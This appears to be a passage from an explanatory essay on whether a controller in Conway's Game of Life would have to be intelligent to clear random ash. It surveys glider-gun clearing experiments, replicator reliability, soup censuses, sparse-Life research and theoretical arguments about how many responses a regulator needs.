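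The fullest plan came from a commenter called Gurkenglas, who thought everything depended on whether Life permits a wall that protects whatever is on one side from anything on the other. If it does, the controller could proceed as follows:

1. Surround the designer's region with the wall, leaving a gate about 100 cells wide. Stack 10,000 gates one behind another, so that chaos would rarely get through them all.
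2. Wait 10^40 steps for the soup outside to settle.
3. Send out ships that cover everything outside in gliders. This stirs the debris up again, but Gurkenglas expected it to leave less disorder in the long run.
4. Repeat this 10^10 times, with a wait of 10^40 steps after each round. By then, only a small number of types of object should remain.
5. Send out ships with sensors to identify each remaining object and run the routine that dismantles it.
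6. Draw the face on the empty grid.

The waiting adds up to 10^50 steps, a tiny fraction of the 10^60 that Flint allows. Gurkenglas also suggested moving the walls outward as the machine expanded, so that an accident would destroy only the newest strip.

The plan's dismantling ships sense and respond to what they find, but only by picking a routine from a stored list. Gurkenglas compared them to the opponents in an ordinary computer game, which run "a bundle of programmed responses". If the plan worked, it would refute the AI hypothesis on the narrow reading.

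There are doubts about each stage. A commenter called Measure was sceptical that any wall could withstand dense random soup, but wondered whether a large empty margin in front of it might help by giving the chaos somewhere to settle before it reached the wall. Experiments are needed to find out whether bombarding ash with gliders removes more debris than it creates. Cunningham warned that sensors are tricky to make, because a sensor that collides with something unexpected creates more chaos to clear up. This is a problem for the controller's whole method of dismantling, which relies on identifying an object before acting on it.

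Flint nevertheless found the plan plausible. He suggested that dismantling arbitrary chaos might be relatively easy in Life, and asked how he could change the control question so that it applied more directly to our own physics. Most of the same doubts apply to an AI, which would also need a wall or a substitute for one, and sensors that don't set off explosions.

### Thinking may come too late

A commenter called chasmani raised a difficulty for intelligent controllers. Information in Life travels about as fast as a glider, so an AI that detected an approaching glider would have no time to build anything in front of it.

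Faster messengers don't solve this in empty space. Cunningham explained why patterns that travel along a row or column at half the speed of light, nominally twice as fast as a glider, gain nothing. A glider takes 4,000 steps to reach a point 1,000 cells across and 1,000 cells down. A messenger moving along rows and columns must cover 2,000 cells at two steps per cell, so it also takes 4,000 steps, even if it can turn the corner without delay. Nothing can cross empty space faster.

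Signals can travel faster through space that already contains suitable objects, up to the full speed of light. Measure suggested laying fuses, structures that relay a signal at half the speed of light or perhaps faster. At full speed, a signal would cover those 1,000 diagonal cells in 1,000 steps and arrive 3,000 steps ahead of the glider. But each fuse works only once, and Measure thought the surroundings would have to be extremely sparse to leave time for rebuilding it. The designer would also have to lay the first fuses before knowing where the gliders would come from.

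Hobson argued more generally that chaotic, fast-changing surroundings favour built-in responses over reasoning. By the time an AI has finished reasoning about such surroundings, they have changed. Only general conclusions about how Life works would still be useful, and a designer could have reached those beforehand and built them in.

That applies while the soup is still active, and again whenever the controller sets off a reaction in the debris. It doesn't apply to settled ash, since most of it either stays as it is or repeats a short cycle. A controller facing such ash could stop and compute for as long as its schedule allowed. The argument against needing an AI there comes from itaibn0, who says the ash is uniform enough for the designer to have done the thinking in advance.

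Flint called chasmani's point a very good one, but replied that signals in a brain also travel far more slowly than photons, and animals still measure large numbers of photons, learn from them and use that knowledge to change their surroundings. They don't have to put something in front of each photon to do this. He added that a photon would disrupt most computing devices that are only ten or a hundred times its size, such as a quantum computer made of a few atoms. People rarely make devices that small because larger ones are easier for creatures of our size to build. In Life, designers start from single cells, so they tend to imagine machines small enough for a glider to wreck.

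A participant in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* added that if a cell corresponds to a quark and a step to the Planck time (an extremely short unit of time used in physics), then an intelligent creature in Life would be the same size and speed as we are. It would seem huge and slow only if measured in cells and steps.

The comparison answers chasmani only if large machines in Life can withstand gliders as animals withstand photons. Size alone doesn't guarantee this. Atoms in a body hold together, so a photon usually does little damage, whereas a glider that hits a Life machine can start a reaction that spreads from part to part. A bigger machine would need spare parts and continual repair to benefit from its size. Animals survive light mainly because of how their bodies are made, without having to think about each photon. If a large AI in Life survived in the same way,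 its protection against gliders would be part of its fixed design, and its thinking would help only with things large and slow enough to think about.

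## Can a fixed procedure clear the debris in the Game of Life?

Nobody has yet demonstrated a machine in Life that can clear ash from a wide area. Working examples exist for most of the other tasks a controller would have to do, as long as the machine starts in empty space.

### Building and copying in empty space

In Life, a universal constructor can build any pattern that gliders can build by arriving from all directions with the right timing. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains that a single stream of gliders can build the same patterns. The stream strikes a distant target called an elbow, often a block. Depending on the spacing of the gliders, the elbow moves further out, moves back or sends a glider off to one side. These sideways gliders hit another target one at a time and gradually turn it into the desired pattern.

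To copy itself, a constructor also needs a description of itself. Von Neumann proposed that the machine first follow this description as instructions for building the child, then copy it without interpreting it and pass the copy on. Goucher (2018), in *Fully self-directed replication*, identifies both uses in a simpler replicator, Christopher Langton's loop, which carries out its instructions four times to build the four sides of a new loop and then copies them once. Larger designs can be extremely slow. Codd's self-replicating computer, which Tim Hutton built in 2010, would need an estimated 1,000 years to copy itself.

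In Life itself, replication came in stages. Gemini, a spaceship (any pattern that travels), moves by rebuilding itself further on, but it never increases in number. A later machine in the same style did copy itself, but according to *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013), each parent could produce only one child, which then blocked it from producing more. Such machines form a line and can't fill an area.

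Goucher's 0E0P metacell doesn't have this limit. It is a large machine that behaves like a single cell in another cellular automaton, and it leaves nothing behind when it switches off. For each of the four sites next to it, a metacell receives a number from 1 to 7 if the site is occupied and counts a 0 if it is vacant. If the numbers are a, b, c and d, it computes 512a + 64b + 8c + d and uses the result to look up its new state in a table of 4,096 entries. If the new state is 0, it destroys itself. Otherwise it builds a copy in every vacant site next to it, sends its new state to all four neighbours and then destroys itself.

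Life already contains a machine, the metacell, that copies itself in all directions, coordinates with its copies and cleans up afterwards, all by looking up numbers in a table. But it treats a site as empty if it receives no signal. In ash, a missing signal would show only that no other metacell was there, and the machine would start building in the middle of the debris.

In November 2022, Life hobbyists completed a design that can build any glider-constructible pattern from 16 gliders, which they later reduced to 15. The recipe is stored in the starting distance between gliders. A signal bounces back and forth between the machine and an approaching object, and each round trip takes half as long as the one before. Whether the distance is odd or even at each halving gives one bit of the recipe. A controller couldn't use this method in Flint's grid, because the first stage alone requires a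 distance of around 2^1,200,000 cells and the grid is less than 2^100 cells wide. The controller doesn't need the method, since the corner has plenty of room for an ordinary recipe.

This design also has to remove its own debris, including enormously long trails. It clears these with corderships, spaceships that fly along a trail and delete it as they pass. A fixed fleet can clear a trail of any length because the trail repeats. The builders had to make allowance for the places where the machine had read a bit, because the debris there was different.

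Single objects are easy to remove too, provided the builder knows what they are. In *Unproven conjectures*, PK22 (2025) used a script to search for ways to destroy still lifes, the stable objects in Life, and found that one or two gliders were enough for every still life that had arisen from soup. PK22 then proposed an 80-cell object that seemed nearly indestructible, and another forum member destroyed it with two gliders. But the script worked from the known shape and position of each object, on an otherwise empty grid. A controller in Flint's problem has none of these advantages, and *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* says that it is hard to destroy an object without knowing what it is.

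### Gliders fired along one lane

The most informative experiments on clearing unknown debris come from *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on the ConwayLife forum. The thread started from an accident in which a member called itaibn, almost certainly Flint's critic itaibn0, disturbed a large pattern that was building glider guns. A chaotic chain reaction destroyed most of the guns, but one survived with debris in front of it. Its gliders gradually broke through the debris and reached open space.

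This suggested a way for a replicator to survive in soup. It could clear a long, narrow path through the debris by shooting gliders, build something at the other end and repeat the process from there. The plan fails if gliders on average add more debris to the path than they remove, so itaibn first tested whether they do.

In an early trial, itaibn waited for the debris from each collision to settle before firing the next glider. The debris grew back over the firing point twice, but the gliders eventually got away and cleared about 460 tiles (cells, counted along the diagonal). Later trials used a script that filled a long diagonal strip with random cells, ran it for 20,000 steps to let it settle, and then created gliders at one spot at a regular interval, called the period.

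| What itaibn fired | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Gliders on one lane, period 1,000 or 200 | The path lengthened |
| Gliders on one lane, period 100 or 30 | The method seemed not to work |
| Gliders on one lane, odd periods | The path sometimes grew by a few thousand tiles, then shrank again |
| Lightweight spaceships, which travel along rows or columns | They seemed unable to form a path |
| 1,000 gliders on one lane, then 1,000 on the next, and so on | This seemed to make a wider path, but itaibn withdrew the result in January 2015 after further tests |

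At period 200, it took about 20 gliders to lengthen the path by one tile. Some paths reached 10,000 tiles, which would take 200,000 gliders and 40 million steps at that rate.

itaibn was open about the weakness of the evidence. The tests were ad hoc, with no statistical analysis, and a path could gain or lose hundreds of tiles by chance. The result for even periods was fairly secure, in itaibn's view, and the result for odd periods less so. A chance fluctuation of a few hundred tiles can't easily explain a path of 10,000, so the main finding is probably sound.

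The published script also made the task easier than it would be for a real machine. Before creating each glider, it erased whatever was at the firing point, so returning debris could never wreck the source, as it could a real gun. The strip was only about 10,000 tiles long, so the longest paths may have reached the end of it. Gliders that left the strip vanished into the empty space on both sides, whereas in Flint's grid they would strike more ash.

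### What can block a path

The first danger other forum members raised was crystals, which are regular growths that form when a steady stream of gliders keeps hitting debris in the same way. Each glider adds a little to the crystal, which slowly grows back towards the gun. One participant warned that a common type forms as soon as the leading glider of a slow, even-period stream hits the wrong kind of block, and so recommended odd periods.

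The tests suggested otherwise. Crystals did form at even periods, but they were wider than the path and eventually hit other debris that broke them up. itaibn suspected that this cycle of growth and destruction helped clear the path, and wondered whether a crystal could make a wide path if there were a reliable way to destroy it afterwards. Nobody in the thread showed how to do that.

Eaters are harder to clear, because a stream of gliders doesn't destroy them. Using published figures for how often different objects occur in ash, itaibn first estimated that a path could run for 2.6 million tiles before it met an eater. But other objects can also survive a stream of gliders. A boat-bit catcher, for example, turns an arriving glider into a boat (a five-cell still life) beside it. The next glider destroys the boat and restores the original arrangement, so the catcher consumes gliders in pairs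 for as long as they keep coming.

Boat-bit catchers can arise without a designer. The blog post *agnbukra 127 million generation ark* (2020) follows a pattern that left one in its debris. The catcher formed around a beacon, a small object that alternates between two states. Gliders in a passing stream alternately made a boat next to the beacon and removed it.

The most common eater in itaibn's tests was the beacon, which can absorb a glider stream of any fixed period. After seeing several paths blocked, itaibn called the figure of 2.6 million tiles a vast overestimate. Even if it were right, a path 10^30 tiles long would meet about 4 × 10^23 eaters, so a gun that fired at a constant rate along one lane would have no chance of crossing Flint's grid. But itaibn said irregular streams should be able to destroy the beacon, and another member suggested firing pseudo-random gliders on close or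 overlapping lanes. Both are still fixed procedures, because a gun can follow a stored irregular schedule without detecting whether a beacon is in the way.

Collisions can also send gliders back. If a glider returns along exactly the lane it left by, the machine can use it as a signal, which itaibn called a ping. The delay gives the length of the path, and if many shots bring no ping, the gliders are probably hitting an eater or a crystal. "Almost-pings", gliders that come back slightly off the lane, are dangerous because they leave new debris in a part of the path that was already clear.

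The comments on Flint's essay discuss a different hazard, which is that a large enough ash field may contain a working glider gun. Cunningham thought that most such guns would be destroyed by the chaos they caused, and that each of the others would end up firing into an eater. A cleaner that removed the eater would then have a stream of gliders coming towards it.

### Why a wider path is harder

In 2021, Cunningham tried to clear a wider path by slowly firing gliders at ash along twenty adjacent lanes. He hoped that each collision would on average destroy more ash than it created. Instead, the collisions created more ash than they destroyed, and a "stalagmite" of ash grew back towards the gliders' source. Another commenter had run the same kind of experiment with glider guns and recognised the result immediately.

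The apparent conflict with itaibn's experiments arises because the two tests measure different things. To keep one lane open, the gliders only have to move debris out of the lane, even if it settles just a few cells to one side. With twenty adjacent lanes, debris that leaves one lane often settles in another, so clearing a wide path requires the collisions to reduce the total amount of debris or push it a long way. This would also explain why itaibn's attempt to widen a path by alternating between two lanes failed.

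The ash is sparse, which should make it easier to clear. Shintyakov (2008), in the newsgroup thread *Ash*, gave its density as about 0.028 "on" cells per cell, almost regardless of the density of the original soup. If an average object has four or five "on" cells, there is roughly one object per 13-by-13 square of cells. But a small collision can easily spread further than that and set off neighbouring objects.

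Cunningham's result counts against firing gliders blindly on a broad front. It doesn't rule out other projectiles or better timing, and it has little bearing on machines that respond to what happens. He later added to his comment that a new technique might be able to clear ash. About a year after Flint's essay appeared, Dave Greene, an experienced builder of Life machines, commented on it that hobbyists had made significant progress, citing experiments from October 2021. He thought a workable cleaner looked much more likely than it had a year before, but said the technology was not yet fully proven and would never be foolproof. His comment is good evidence that informed opinion had shifted, but weaker evidence that a cleaner exists.

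The search was still going on in the summer of 2026. According to *Construction Challenges and Ideas* (2026), another ConwayLife thread, PK22 was looking for groups of spaceships that travel along rows and columns and would clear ash when fired together. In one pair, however, both spaceships can be absorbed by a block that survives the collision. Blocks are among the most common objects in ash, so this would sometimes happen during clearing. Other members competed to build the smallest oscillator around the block's reaction with the spaceships.

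### Testing space one cell at a time

Greene had described a more cautious kind of cleaner in January 2009, in his reply to Shintyakov. It would reach out from behind a screen of blocks and test nearby space one cell at a time. Each test would use a reaction that behaves in a known way in empty space and, ideally, destroys most common objects if it meets them. Greene stressed that this reaction was hypothetical. It would have to handle blocks, beehives and boats in every orientation, and blinkers (the alternating rows of three) in either phase.

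A participant in *Life inside the game of life* described a similar device in more detail:

1. The parent machine fires gliders along a path until the path is probably clear.
2. It pushes an elbow out to the far end and uses it to set up a test.
3. The test makes a spark, a brief burst of "on" cells that dies out by itself, next to the cell in question. If the cell and its surroundings are empty, the reaction also sends back a glider, which a small object at the elbow turns towards the parent.
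4. If the glider arrives on time, the parent moves on to the next cell.
5. If it doesn't, the parent assumes that something has gone wrong. It clears the path again, pushes out a new elbow and restarts the tests from the first cell.

When every cell in the area has passed, the machine builds a copy of itself there.

The restart rule lets the machine deal with rare objects without identifying them. If the spark hits a rare object and sets off an explosion, the explosion will probably turn the object into ordinary ash, which is mostly blocks, blinkers and other common things that the spark is meant to handle.

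Greene pointed out that an eater might absorb the test reaction without changing, and the machine would then repeat the same failed test forever. He suggested that the machine could count its failures and switch to a different test after several in a row. An unlucky arrangement of debris could also send back a false all-clear glider, and the machine would then start building on top of the debris.

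The participant's main doubt was about ordinary ash. Each explosion might leave more debris than the machine had removed since the last one, in which case the machine would never finish. This is Cunningham's problem on a smaller scale. Careful testing helps only if the spark removes more debris on average than its accidents create, and nobody in the thread had found such a spark.

All of these designs face the difficulty that Cunningham raised about sensors. A later commenter on LessWrong argued that it probably makes the problem insoluble. A machine can easily find out whether a region is empty, but a probe that hits ash usually makes it grow, with effects that are very hard to predict, and the disturbed ash may send gliders back at the machine. By the time an echo returns, the object that produced it may no longer exist.

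That argument is strongest against machines that have to identify an object before removing it, like the dismantling ships in Gurkenglas's plan. The spark-tester only has to detect whether the space is empty, which the commenter agreed is easy. A machine of this kind is meant to disturb the debris, so its success depends on whether the disturbances eventually die down.

### How reliable a cleaner would have to be

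A replicator that clears its own building sites can fail quite often and still spread. The participant who described the spark test said it must fail less than half the time. Suppose each machine tries once to copy itself. It succeeds with probability p, leaving two machines. Otherwise, the accident destroys the parent and leaves none. The average number left is 2p, which is more than one when p is more than a half. If parents usually survive a failed attempt, they can fail more often and still spread.

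Even a population that grows on average can die out early by chance. In this simple model, the descendants of a single machine die out with probability (1 − p)/p, which is 2/3 if p is 0.6. If the designer starts with twelve machines whose lines survive or die out independently, the probability that all twelve lines die out is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. A machine that fails four times in ten could therefore still meet Flint's threshold of 99%.

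The model is too optimistic in treating failures as independent. A machine that explodes would scatter debris over its neighbours, and machines in the middle of a colony have no free sites to copy themselves into. The population can also grow while debris remains on the grid. If two attempts in five end in an explosion, the surviving machines have to clear the wreckage before anything can draw a recognisable face.

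Succeeding six times in ten is also much harder than it sounds, because each attempt means clearing a whole building site. Greene expected a replicator with a cleaner attached to be much larger than one designed for empty space. Rendell's Turing machine occupies about 6.6 billion cells, and a site of that size would contain roughly 40 million pieces of ash. A machine would have an even chance of clearing it only if it averaged no more than about one fatal accident for every 55 million objects. Accidents that only force a restart don't count towards this limit, so the shield and the repair routine may matter more than the quality of the spark.

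itaibn suggested a way to reduce the size of the site. The new machine could consist of small logic gates joined by long, narrow glider paths, so that only the places where the paths cross would need clearing. The builder could simply act as if each gate were already there, and keep trying until it was. This makes better use of the one method that the experiments support, but it leaves the machine spread out among ash, with every path exposed to almost-pings.

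### How much time the cleaning would take

By a rough estimate, a cleaner of this kind would be fast enough for Flint's deadline of 10^60 steps if nothing blocked it. At one glider every 200 steps, using 20 gliders per tile takes 4,000 steps per tile. A path between opposite corners of the grid is 10^30 tiles long, so clearing it would take about 4 × 10^33 steps.

To clear the whole area, cleaners would have to work in parallel. The grid contains 10^60 cells, and at 4,000 steps per cell, a single gun that cleared one diagonal line after another would need 4 × 10^63 steps. If each pass cleared a band ten lines wide, the gun would still need 4 × 10^62 steps, which is 400 times too long.

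A few thousand guns would bring the total down to 10^60 steps, and the corner has room for far more. But gliders fired from the corner can reach only the diagonals that pass through it, about one in ten billion. To reach the rest, the controller has to build guns or reflectors further out or send machines that copy themselves, and either way it has to clear building sites in the ash.

Replicators would have a great deal of time to clear debris. Suppose each one needs a site a million cells wide, which is much larger than Rendell's machine. Moving along rows and columns, they could reach the far corner in about 2 × 10^24 generations of replicators, so each generation could take 5 × 10^35 steps, or 5 × 10^23 steps for every cell of the site. Greene's cleaner would be extremely slow because it restarts from the first cell after every mishap, but it could restart an enormous number of times and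 still meet the deadline. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle for a cleaner that makes steady progress, though a cleaner that adds more debris than it removes on average will fail however long it runs.

### Whether any of these cleaners would be intelligent

The guns in itaibn's and Cunningham's experiments had no sensors. They fired on a fixed schedule, and the path grew or shrank depending on how the collisions turned out. If such a machine could clear a wide area, it would refute the narrow reading of the AI hypothesis, provided the rest of the controller was equally simple.

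Greene's cleaner uses feedback. Each test gives it one bit of information, whether the glider came back, and it continues or restarts accordingly. With his extra safeguard, it also counts failures and switches to another stored test. This could loosely be called perception and action, but the cleaner doesn't identify what it has hit.

The LessWrong participant quoted earlier on the weakness of eaters imagined a machine that does something more like thinking. It would send out a probe, wait for an echo, and work out how likely each possible arrangement of objects was, allowing for changes the probe had made. It would then use those probabilities to choose the next probe. After enough rounds, it could identify the arrangement and remove both the original debris and the debris from its probes. A machine that did this for objects its designer had never considered would have a fair claim to inner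 intelligence.

Nobody has built this machine either, and like Greene's, it would have to survive its own probes. Its advantage would be in handling objects that defeat every stored test. If irregular streams and repeated explosions eventually break up all such objects, a simple cleaner can treat them like any other debris. But if some of them survive everything on the list and block the way often enough to matter, a colony might have to work out what they are to keep spreading.

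## How does structure between the smallest and largest scales change the answer?

A controller gains from thinking only if it keeps meeting things its designer didn't prepare for. How often that happens depends on its surroundings. itaibn0 therefore contrasted our universe, which has stars, planets and raindrops below the scale at which it looks uniform, with dense Life, which has only small debris.

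On this view, dense Life lacks intermediate-scale structure, meaning varied, organised objects larger than the smallest parts of a world and smaller than the scale at which it looks uniform. If itaibn0 is right, uniformity makes a world easy to control only if the world is uniform down to small scales.

itaibn0 had two reservations. One was that unknown patterns might make Life more varied than it seems. The other was that our own universe may demand less than people assume. If life is rare in it, itaibn0 expects that controlling it would take less inner intelligence than a human has. That would still leave room for a good deal of perception and cognition, so it doesn't refute the AI hypothesis even if it is right.

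### What the censuses found

Between 2009 and 2011, many Life hobbyists contributed to Nathaniel Johnston's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search*, a census of the objects that random starting patterns, or soups, leave behind. Their computers filled a 20-by-20 square at random, with each cell equally likely to be on or off, let it settle on an otherwise empty grid and identified what remained. They counted about 175 billion objects from at least 6.4 billion soups.

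Of the stationary objects, 33.8% were blocks, 31.4% were blinkers and 18.0% were beehives (six-cell stable objects). The ten most common kinds accounted for 99.5%, and the twenty most common for all but about one object in 3,600. These shares imply that identifying the next stationary object's kind takes about 2.3 bits on average, about as much information as a choice among five equally common kinds. Of the travelling objects, 99.8% were gliders.

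Even the few soups that leave something growing forever show little variety. *A single switch engine which survives* reports that by June 2018, after trillions of census results, every such pattern from an asymmetric soup had grown from the same object, the switch engine. This small pattern travels diagonally and leaves debris behind it. On its own it soon destroys itself, but Charles Corderman found two stabilised types, one that lays a trail of blocks and a rarer one that emits gliders.

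So the census supports itaibn0's picture of typical ash, but it is weaker evidence about rare objects. At roughly one object per 13-by-13 square, Flint's grid would hold about 6 × 10^57 pieces of ash, so a kind too rare to appear in the census could still occur something like 10^46 times. Rare arrangements should also occur in the starting soup. Any particular 14-by-14 arrangement of cells has a probability of 2^-196, so it should appear about ten times in 10^60 random cells. Nearly all of these will break up within a few steps because active soup surrounds them. Some might still survive and grow into something unfamiliar, a possibility itaibn0's first reservation leaves open.

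*Self-organized criticality in the 'Game of Life'* (1989) seems to conflict with itaibn0's picture. Bak, Chen and Creutz argued in it that local configurations in Life organise themselves into a critical state, and that this produces scale-free structure, meaning structure with no typical size. If they are right, the middle scales aren't featureless, but even large clusters would still be made of small objects such as blocks and blinkers. Scale-free behaviour would therefore matter more for how far an accident could spread than for how many kinds of object a controller would meet. It is also hard to establish, because a grid of limited size can't show whether the pattern continues at larger sizes.

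Some other rules do produce structure at the middle scales from a random start. The blog post *Emergence* describes runs of Star Wars, a cellular automaton in which an "on" cell that fails to survive must pass through two further states before it can turn on again. On a 480-by-480 grid, random noise eventually became a set of static islands with oscillating edges. Some of the edges emitted regular streams of spaceships, which collided and interacted. An overnight run on a 4,096-by-4,096 grid produced two stable feedback loops, one of which could store information as a chain of pulses. The post contrasts this with Life, where nobody had yet seen even a glider gun arise from random soup. A uniformly random start therefore doesn't rule out mid-scale structure, and the scarcity of such structure in Life must be partly due to Life's rule.

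### Very sparse Life

The starting density also matters. Nick Gotts has spent years studying infinite Game of Life grids in which almost every cell starts off. Let ε be the chance that a cell starts on, say one in a thousand. Lone cells die at once. It takes three "on" cells close together to leave anything lasting, either a block or a blinker. Ignoring constant factors, the density of these is ε^3, or one per billion cells. Gliders need five cells and have a density of ε^5. A search by Paul Callahan, which Gotts reports in the forum thread *Making switch-engines*, found that the smallest patterns that grow forever need ten. They are all switch engines, and their density is ε^10, or one per 10^30 cells.

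A glider in such a field flies for around ε^-3 steps, or a billion, before it hits a blonk. The collision sometimes sends out several new gliders, which hit other blonks or come back and hit the debris of earlier collisions. *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game* (2014) recounts that Rich Schroeppel and others had worked out much of this by 1992. Schroeppel showed that these chain reactions would eventually produce arbitrarily long convoys of gliders heading the same way. Since a suitable convoy aimed at a single block can build complicated machines, he conjectured that one of these convoys would eventually build a replicator.

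Gotts looked for something less ambitious, a chain reaction that builds a switch engine. His "standard collision sequences" start with one glider or R-pentomino and widely scattered blonks. The site of one collision can affect another only by sending gliders or other travelling patterns. When a participant in the thread proposed a solution with one glider and four blinkers, another ruled it out because its parts interacted in other ways. For more than a decade, Gotts's best sequence needed 49 blonks. He reduced this to 43 after another member found a way to make a switch engine by firing seven gliders at a block. He guessed that the minimum was below ten and could prove that it was more than two.

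Any one glider is extremely unlikely to complete one of these sequences, but in a sparse enough field the sequences must produce far more switch engines than were there by chance at the start. By about ε^-3 steps, each glider has some fixed probability c, independent of ε, of having completed a given sequence. Constructed switch engines would then have a density of about c × ε^5, compared with ε^10 for those present from the start. The ratio is c/ε^5, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, however small c is.

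The number of blonks matters because the shortest sequences finish first. At a tenth of the time a glider takes on average to have one collision, the chance that a sequence of b collisions has finished is roughly 10^-b. That is one in a billion for a sequence with nine blonks and one in 10^43 for Gotts's best. Gotts therefore expected patterns from the shortest sequences to dominate sparse Life eventually.

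Their effect on the field is less certain. If each switch engine ran for ε^-3 steps and laid blocks all the way, the blocks in the trails would have a density of about ε^5 × ε^-3 = ε^2. If ε is one in a thousand, this is a thousand times the density of the original blonks. But the calculation assumes that nothing obstructs the engines, and by then the trails would be obstructing each other. They might divide the plane into closed compartments and bring everything to a stop. Some other pattern might prevent this, or break through the walls. Gotts proved only that either the growing patterns eventually make the field much denser than it was, or the ones built by collisions come to outnumber the ones present at the start.

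Gotts also thought that most switch engines would die. A glider that crosses the stream from a glider-emitting engine can leave a blockage, which later gliders in the stream enlarge. He expected the remains to act as "catalytic structures, generating further complexity". LifeWiki's entry *Nick Gotts* credits him with showing that self-organised construction in sparse fields leads to coherent structures. He describes branching feedback networks that link small events to large ones, and has suggested that similar networks may have preceded natural selection in the real world.

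This doesn't change the answer to Flint's original question. He sets each cell by a coin flip, and starting grids this sparse make up a vanishingly small share of the possibilities. But Gotts's work shows that Life's rule alone doesn't explain the lack of structure in dense Life, because the same rule produces large structures from a sparse start.

Large structures can be repetitive, however. A fleet like the corderships might be able to delete a trail of blocks, even if it were a billion cells long, because the trail repeats. Sparse fields also give a machine more room. A participant in *Life inside the game of life* thought clearing a building site was much more likely to work in the ash from a sparse soup than in ordinary ash. The machine would have more trouble in places where something has hit a trail. If Gotts is right about the remains, there would be many such places, and they wouldn't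 all be alike.

### Structure that a machine can use

Structure in the surroundings can also be useful. Another participant in the same thread, apparently Gotts, remarked that all the replicators people have designed for Life need empty or uniform space, even if they have to clear it themselves, whereas living things exploit "structured inhomogeneities" in their non-living environment. A bacterium, for example, moves towards places with more food, which it could not do if food were equally common everywhere.

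This complicates itaibn0's argument a little. Varied surroundings make a controller's job harder, but they also offer it materials, shelter and energy, and the more kinds of thing it can tell apart, the more it can use. In ash, a block in a convenient place could serve as a target for construction gliders, but there isn't much else to exploit. Still, bacteria and trees exploit their surroundings without reasoning about them, so the remark gives a reason why intelligence might help in a structured world but doesn't show that a controller there must have it.

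### Surroundings that the designer can't foresee

The designer of a controller can use everything in the census, because they can study ash for as long as necessary before choosing the controller's pattern. This is why Vanessa Kosoy objects that a controller in Flint's problem has nothing important to learn and so needn't be an AI.

She suggested a way to change the problem so that learning would matter. Instead of using coin flips for the rest of the grid, one could draw the filling from "something like the Solomonoff prior". This is a probability distribution, named after Ray Solomonoff, that favours whatever a short program can produce. To draw from it, one chooses the bits of a program by coin flips, runs the program on a universal computer and uses its output to fill the cells. A given program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^-|p|, so the probability of a filling x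 is

P(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that output x.

Any filling produced by a 100-bit program has a probability of at least 2^-100, or about 10^-30. Under Flint's coin flips, every filling has a probability of 2^-(10^60 − 10^40), which is far smaller. So regular fillings that would never occur by coin flips become common.

Two of the simplest fillings behave very differently. If every cell outside the corner is "on", nearly all of them have eight "on" neighbours and die at the next step, leaving the controller a nearly empty area. If the filling is a lattice of two-by-two blocks with gaps one cell wide, nothing in it ever changes, because the blocks are stable and each "off" cell between them has four "on" neighbours, so it stays off. This field has about sixteen times as many "on" cells as ordinary ash, and a cleaning routine tuned on ordinary ash could easily fail in it.

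A designer could foresee both of these. Longer programs are harder to foresee, since they might place glider guns at intervals given by some obscure formula, or fill one region with a dense soup and the next with machinery. Detecting the regularity would help a controller a great deal. After examining a few hundred blocks in the lattice, it could predict where the blocks would be for the next 10^30 cells.

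That makes learning valuable, but Kosoy needs the slightly stronger claim that learning is necessary. If one routine cleared every likely filling, a controller could use it without identifying the filling. If no machine could break into a lattice of blocks, learning about the lattice wouldn't help. Learning becomes necessary when different fillings need different treatments and there are too many fillings for the designer to store every treatment and have the controller try each in turn.

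Kosoy's other suggestion, that the controller should have to learn the rules of the automaton, is harder to apply. The controller is a pattern that runs on those rules, so a designer who didn't know them couldn't lay out a working computer. The designer would have to be given partial knowledge of the rules, perhaps a guarantee that a certain kind of circuit works, and the controller would have to discover the rest.

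### How many responses a controller needs

A toy model makes the role of storage clearer. It is only an illustration, and it isn't a model of real ash. Suppose that every object in a controller's path has k parts, each of one of m kinds, and that each combination calls for its own response. There are then m^k situations. With ten kinds and three parts, a table of 1,000 responses covers all of them. With ten kinds and 100 parts there are 10^100 situations, and Flint's corner has 10^40 cells. Even at one cell per response, the table would be 10^60 times too big for it. (Ashby's law of requisite variety is a general statement about how many responses a regulator needs.)

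If the controller can deal with each part separately, it needs ten responses for each of the 100 positions, or 1,000 entries in all, the same as for the three-part objects. The objects can still take 10^100 possible forms, but the controller no longer needs a separate entry for each one.

In intermediate cases, the right way to treat a part depends on a run of w neighbouring parts, including the part itself, and the table needs about k × m^w entries. It has 10,000 entries for pairs and fills the corner for runs of 38. A table becomes impossible when too many parts have to be considered together, but an object can have a great many parts without difficulty if they don't affect one another.

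Ash is harder to predict than the toy model in one way, because an object's position matters as well as its kind. An object of one of ten kinds that can sit anywhere in a 13-by-13 square has 1,690 possibilities, not counting orientations. Twelve neighbouring objects have about 5 × 10^38 arrangements, and thirteen have more than the corner has cells. So if a collision can set off a dozen neighbouring objects, no table can hold the result for every arrangement. Cleaners like Greene's don't need such a table because they don't predict anything. They start again on whatever a reaction leaves, which splits the problem up over time.

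A controller can also store its responses as a rule instead of a table. Suppose the right response depends on whether the number of parts of a certain kind is odd or even. Changing a single part can change the answer, so the controller can't treat the parts separately. But a machine that reads the parts in order and flips one bit whenever it reads a part of that kind will get all 10^100 cases right. Such a machine is hardly intelligent, because its designer already knew the short rule and built it in.

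Variety alone therefore doesn't require a controller to be intelligent. A fixed design is likely to fail when the right response depends on many parts together and the designer has no short rule for finding it, because nobody worked one out or because nobody foresaw the objects. Rival controllers would be the extreme case, since they could rearrange themselves in response to whatever the controller did.

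Even then, trial and error might be enough if mistakes had minor consequences and good responses were fairly common. But a single machine has time for fewer than 10^60 trials before Flint's deadline. If only one response in 10^100 works, the machine will almost certainly not find one by chance. It would have to use what it learned from each failure to choose the next attempt, and inner intelligence would make a difference in doing that.

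## Do theorems about regulators show that a controller must be intelligent?

Several theorems from control theory and machine learning look like parts of a proof of the AI hypothesis, though none of them is about Life. They concern agents that pursue goals and regulators, which are devices that keep something in a desired state despite disturbances. The oldest theorem is about how many responses a regulator needs, and the later ones are about whether it must contain a model of what it regulates.

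### Counting responses

W. Ross Ashby was a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He reasoned that a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will get two different outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on his result, puts it as a formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

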